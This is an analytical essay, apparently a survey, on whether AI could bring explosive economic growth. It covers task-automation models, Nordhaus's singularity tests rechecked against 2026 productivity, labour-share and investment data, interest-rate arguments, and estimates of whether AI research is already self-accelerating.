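Even if each obstacle is unlikely to hold growth down, the chance that at least one will can be high. If five independent obstacles each have a 15% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 56%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are not independent, because several matter only if the elasticity is low. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most or all work arrives.

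### How fast automation has to spread

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to Jones and Tonetti that a task stops being a bottleneck once machines can do it cheaply. Once none of the weak links is human labour, the post argues, the elasticity of substitution between tasks matters little, and the timing of general-purpose robots matters most. The post predicts such robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's slower projection implies that machines will not match people at general work until the 2040s or later. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

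The reply is correct, but the question then becomes when the remaining tasks will be automated. The post's main evidence is that AI can complete longer and longer tasks on computers, and the post assumes that this trend will extend to physical work. In the task model, automating the last tasks raises the ceiling on output the most, so a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay most of the gain.

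In the extension by Davidson and colleagues, growth can explode despite bottlenecks. The task model also gives an idea of how fast automation must spread for this to happen. Suppose machines have made the automated tasks plentiful and people do not improve at the rest. The table gives the percentage of the remaining tasks that machines must take over each year to sustain a given growth rate in output per person.

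| Growth per year | If ε = 0.3 | If ε = 0.5 | If ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 17% | 12% | 7.6% |

A constant pace of automation produces only exponential growth. For growth to keep accelerating, machines must take over the remaining tasks at an ever faster rate.

The estimated historical rates of automation are far below what 30% growth would require. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year in private business, 3.2% in the software industry and 4.2% in the computer industry. The rate for private business has been fairly stable since 1950, falling slightly since 2000, while the rate for software has risen. These series end between 2017 and 2023, so they reflect little of the effect of recent AI.

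Automation could still speed itself up, because it raises output and some of the extra output pays for research that leads to more automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the strength of this feedback is approximately

Φ = (h + x/(1−ε)) / g

Here g is the initial growth rate of output, x is the initial rate of automation, and h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks. The top of the fraction is the growth that the resulting automation and improvement can support. If this is more than the growth that made them possible, Φ is above 1 and growth accelerates without limit, even with a constant population. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth in output per person is Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth, and it fades once the population stops growing.

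With growth of 3%, an h of 0.5% and an elasticity of 0.3, machines must take over at least 1.75% of the remaining tasks each year for Φ to reach 1. The estimate for private business is 1.7%, so by this formula the US economy has been almost exactly at the point where growth would no longer depend on population. The estimates are too rough to show which side of that point it has been on. Φ is 1.3 if the elasticity is 0.5, and less than 0.6 if ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two.

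## What current economic data show

Jones and Tonetti's formula needs inputs that nobody has measured well. Another approach is to work out which official statistics would change as growth began to accelerate, and then check them. The Yale economist William Nordhaus did this for the United States in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015; final version published in 2021). He tested the conditions under which growth would accelerate without limit and concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

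### Replacing other inputs with information

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus argued that cheaper computing could transform growth only if information could easily replace other goods and inputs, because people still need food and producers still need labour, energy and materials.

If consumers spent a growing share of their income on goods that get cheaper quickly, economic growth would rise towards the growth rate of the fastest-improving industry, but no further. In US data on 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929, Nordhaus instead found a mild form of Baumol's cost disease, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

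Only substitution in production can make growth accelerate without limit. In Nordhaus's model, output is

Y = F(AK, L)

K is information capital, such as computers and software, A is its productivity, and L stands for labour and all other inputs. The growth rate of output is

g_Y = α(g_A + g_K) + (1−α)n

where α is capital's share of income, n is the growth rate of labour, and g_A and g_K are the growth rates of A and K. What happens to α depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour.

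- If the elasticity is below 1, α falls towards zero as information becomes plentiful, and output per person eventually stops growing.
- If it is exactly 1, α stays the same and output per person grows at a constant rate, equal to g_A × α/(1−α). With α at one third, that is half the rate at which information capital improves.
- If it is above 1, α rises towards 1, and output becomes proportional to AK.

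In the last case people reinvest a share s of output, so (leaving out depreciation) the growth rate approaches

g_Y = g_A + sY/K

Better machines raise output per unit of capital (Y/K), so growth keeps accelerating without becoming hyperbolic, as in the earlier model of full automation. Nordhaus defines the "Singularity" as the time when growth passes 20% a year, below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

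In his simulation, labour is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes very fast only after about 70 years. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80 because output grows faster than their share shrinks. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share passes 80%.

### Nordhaus's tests

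The tests changed from version to version. The first six in the table come from the January 2017 revision. The last two come from other versions, described in Futurism and in an online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Estimates from 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014 | Ambiguous |
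| Productivity growth rising | A peak in the 1950s, and about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | A rise of almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | A slow fall in capital relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | A rise, mainly in intellectual property | Positive, but over 100 years away |
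| Hidden gains from computing appearing in other industries | No broad acceleration in 1987–2014 | Negative |
| Capital goods getting cheaper faster | Slow price falls outside computing | Negative |
| Wage growth rising | A slowdown | Negative |

The sixth test addresses the objection that official statistics miss most of the benefits of computing. If statisticians underestimated how much an airline's computers had improved, the airline would appear to produce more from the same inputs, so its measured productivity would jump. Nordhaus found no such pattern across industries.

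This test cannot detect benefits that go directly to consumers, such as better phones. Nordhaus calculated that consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of national output. He wrote that if statistics understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, they would understate growth in the whole economy by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points. An error of that size would matter in a debate about slow growth, but it is too small to hide a singularity.

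A more serious weakness is that the model leaves out research. Its tests check whether machines are replacing other inputs in production, so they would miss an acceleration that began with machines improving technology. The tests also assume that past substitution is a guide to the future. An AI that could do most jobs would change how easily capital replaces labour, and Nordhaus acknowledges that the elasticity of substitution need not be constant.

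### The same tests in 2026

The result for productivity has changed the most. Productivity growth was slowing when Nordhaus wrote, but it no longer is. Output per hour in US business outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

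The recovery has only brought productivity growth back to normal, however. Quartz (2026) reported in June that growth had averaged 2.1% a year since 1947. Sandy Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculated a higher average of 2.7% a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. But choosing a starting date because growth picked up then inflates the average.

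These figures measure output per hour, whereas Nordhaus looked mainly at total factor productivity. Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment. Revisions can also be large. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised the growth rate since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% after lowering its estimates of hours worked and adding a new quarter. This increase is more than a quarter of the improvement over the 2007–2019 rate.

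One year of fast productivity growth is weak evidence of a faster trend. British output per hour rose by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% a year from 1997 to 2024, according to News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026). But it was only 8.8% higher than in 2019, which is growth of about 1.2% a year. The Office for National Statistics had also just changed its method, which raised the 1997–2024 average from 1.1% to 1.3%.

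The test of capital's share is still positive, and more clearly so than before. The Tribune reports that US workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, down from 53.7% in the first quarter and the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counted all other income as capital's, which puts capital's share at 47%. It would take another 70 years to reach 80% at his rate of 0.47 points a year, or 24 years at the pace seen between the first and third quarters.

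Neither extrapolation follows from his model, which does not produce a straight line. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker (AK/L). Raising capital's share from 47% to 80% therefore requires about 1,900 times as much effective capital per worker. If capital improved by 10% a year, as in the simulation, and its quantity per worker grew by 3% a year, that would take about 60 years, or less if investment accelerated.

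Nordhaus warned that nobody understood well why capital's share was rising, and that housing or measurement errors might explain part of the rise. The cause of the latest fall in labour's share is also unclear, because either automation or higher profit margins would produce it.

Wage growth still does not match Nordhaus's model, which implies that wages grow faster as capital's share rises. Real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In the year to the second quarter, it had fallen by 0.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). A falling labour share with weak wage growth is bad for workers, but the model does not predict that combination just before a singularity.

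The strongest figures are for investment. US capital investment grew at an annual rate of 21.8% in the third quarter of 2026, its third double-digit quarter in a row, according to Head Topics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026). Output grew at 4.3%, revised up from 3.4%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). Head Topics attributes the revision mainly to AI-related investment and consumption, and quotes economists who warn that investment may slow as investors look more critically at what AI companies are worth.

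A data centre adds to measured output while people are building it, whether or not anyone later becomes more productive by using it. The boom shows that companies expect a lot from AI, and it probably raises information capital's share of the capital stock, but it is not evidence that growth has become self-sustaining. US statisticians estimate the capital stock only once a year, so quarterly figures are not enough to settle the two tests that depend on it.

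### Real interest rates

Nordhaus tested for changes that have already happened. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at what investors expect. If people expected to be much richer in 20 years, they would have less reason to save now. Lenders would demand more interest and borrowers would be willing to pay it, so long-term interest rates would rise today. Fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because people would have less reason to save money they might not live to spend.

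The standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + θg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ is people's impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If growth were certain to jump to 30% a year after 20 years, a 30-year bond would have to pay more than 12% a year. Long-term real rates were far lower when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in 2023, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

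The test is good at ruling out that investors confidently expect explosive growth, but not that they give it a small probability. With the same numbers, a 50% chance of the jump gives a 30-year rate of 5.1%, and a 10% chance gives 3.3%. If investors thought explosive growth was possible but unlikely, rates would be almost the same as if they ignored it. Government borrowing and a boom in data centres also raise interest rates, so a moderate rise would be hard to interpret. Investors' expectations can also be wrong.

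### The strength of the AI research loop

If the acceleration starts in AI research, it should appear there before it appears in national statistics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, estimates whether AI already improves itself fast enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. In its simplest form, the condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

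- λ/β for AI software, the return to research effort
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve

The first number is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises this index by about 0.065 points. The threshold is therefore about a 15% increase in research effort per point, because at that rate a 1% gain in efficiency would lead to 1% more research effort and, in time, to another 1% gain in efficiency.

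Nobody has measured the second number directly, so Cunningham and his colleagues used a rough substitute. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that a newer model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold rise. Cunningham and his colleagues consider the engineers' estimate too high.

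But 9% is an average, and the effect has probably been growing. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 points, the effect would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The next table applies the same calculation to other estimates the paper cites, assuming research effort still triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Rise in research effort needed per point |
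|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The engineers' 9% would be enough under the highest estimate, but research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. Two of the economists, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The paper provides stronger evidence that the loop already matters than that it is still too weak.

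Even a self-sustaining loop might mainly improve AI at tasks whose answers can be checked quickly, such as making software run faster. Some of these gains also have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, further optimization can at most double its use of the chip. The paper therefore predicts spurts of progress that fade unless AI also improves the parts of the system that limit progress.

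### What AI companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence on automated AI research comes from companies that profit from a reputation for fast progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of their figures, some from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share of code written by Claude comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, which describes the same Anthropic report. Everything in the table is self-reported by companies or surveyed workers.

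| Measure | Reported result | Source of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of engineers using Claude | About 4 times as high | Anthropic's own engineers |
| Productivity of technical workers using AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | Workers in a METR survey |
| Code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as much as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's code written by Claude | 80%, up from less than 5% | Anthropic |
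| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 64%, up from 50% for the 2025 models | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing power used for AI coding | 100 times as high as six months earlier | OpenAI |

The measures all point in the same direction, but none of them tracks the speed of AI progress itself. Engineers can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and OpenAI's hundredfold rise started from an unknown and probably tiny share. Experiments give less favorable results than surveys. In a 2025 trial that the paper cites, AI tools made experienced software developers less productive, although those tools were much weaker than today's.

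Even if engineers' productivity really had risen fourfold, the speed of research would probably not have doubled. Salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to one estimate in the paper, and most of the rest is computing power. If labour's exponent in research equals that share, four times as much effective labour makes research about 1.6 times as fast, and doubling the speed would take an eightfold gain. It would take even more if labour and experiments are hard to substitute.

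### Whether the statistics would show an acceleration in time

A common objection to all tests that use economic data is that they would detect nothing until late. An industry that starts small can grow extremely fast with little effect on total output. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If an industry makes up 0.1% of output and triples every year while everything else stays the same, it adds 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third. Someone looking for explosive growth would see hardly any sign of it for two years and then have very little warning.

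The comparison exaggerates the speed, because some spending on AI replaces other spending. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that AI's measured contribution to output is small relative to its measured capabilities. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Some of the gap comes from measurement, since people value free chatbots at far more than the companies earn from them. Much of it arises because bottlenecks limit how far gains on single tasks can raise total output.

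The objection therefore holds against using productivity as a warning sign. It is less convincing against Nordhaus's other tests, because capital's share and information capital should rise well before growth reaches 20% a year, as they do for decades in his simulation. And if today's statistics could not reveal an approaching acceleration, a year of good productivity figures is not evidence for one either. The research loop is a better place to look for early signs, but AI companies hold most of the data and publish only some of it. Cunningham and his colleagues ask them to report what they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour, and to test how much each new model speeds up research.

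### What firms and forecasters expect

On average, the executives in the same survey expect AI to raise their firm's productivity by 1.4% and its output by 0.8% over the next three years. Spread evenly, the productivity gain is less than half a percentage point a year. Added to the recent US rate of 2.2%, it would bring growth in output per hour to about 2.7%, which matches a good decade by historical standards but is far below explosive growth. Because the executives expect productivity to rise more than output, they also expect to need slightly less labour.

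Their forecast is close to the slower of Jones and Tonetti's projections, in which growth rises only gradually. It is also short-term, and managers can judge their own firm better than a technology that does not exist yet. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter puts the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably less than 50% on economic arguments alone. The commenter thinks periods of slow growth tend to persist, which should delay Roodman's median date of 2047 by at least 20 to 40 years, to 2067–2087 or later.

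People who study AI expect faster change, though the forecasts here are about AI progress, not economic growth. In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance, and forecasters with good track records an 8% chance, that the growth of effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark knows the technology well, but his company gains from such expectations.

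The two groups cannot both be right for long, because AI development needs money from the rest of the economy. If spending on AI started at 1% of output and tripled every year while output barely grew, it would reach 81% after four years. Halperin calls this running out of GDP. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that the paper cites. Unless AI raises output much faster than the executives expect, investment in it will have to grow more slowly.
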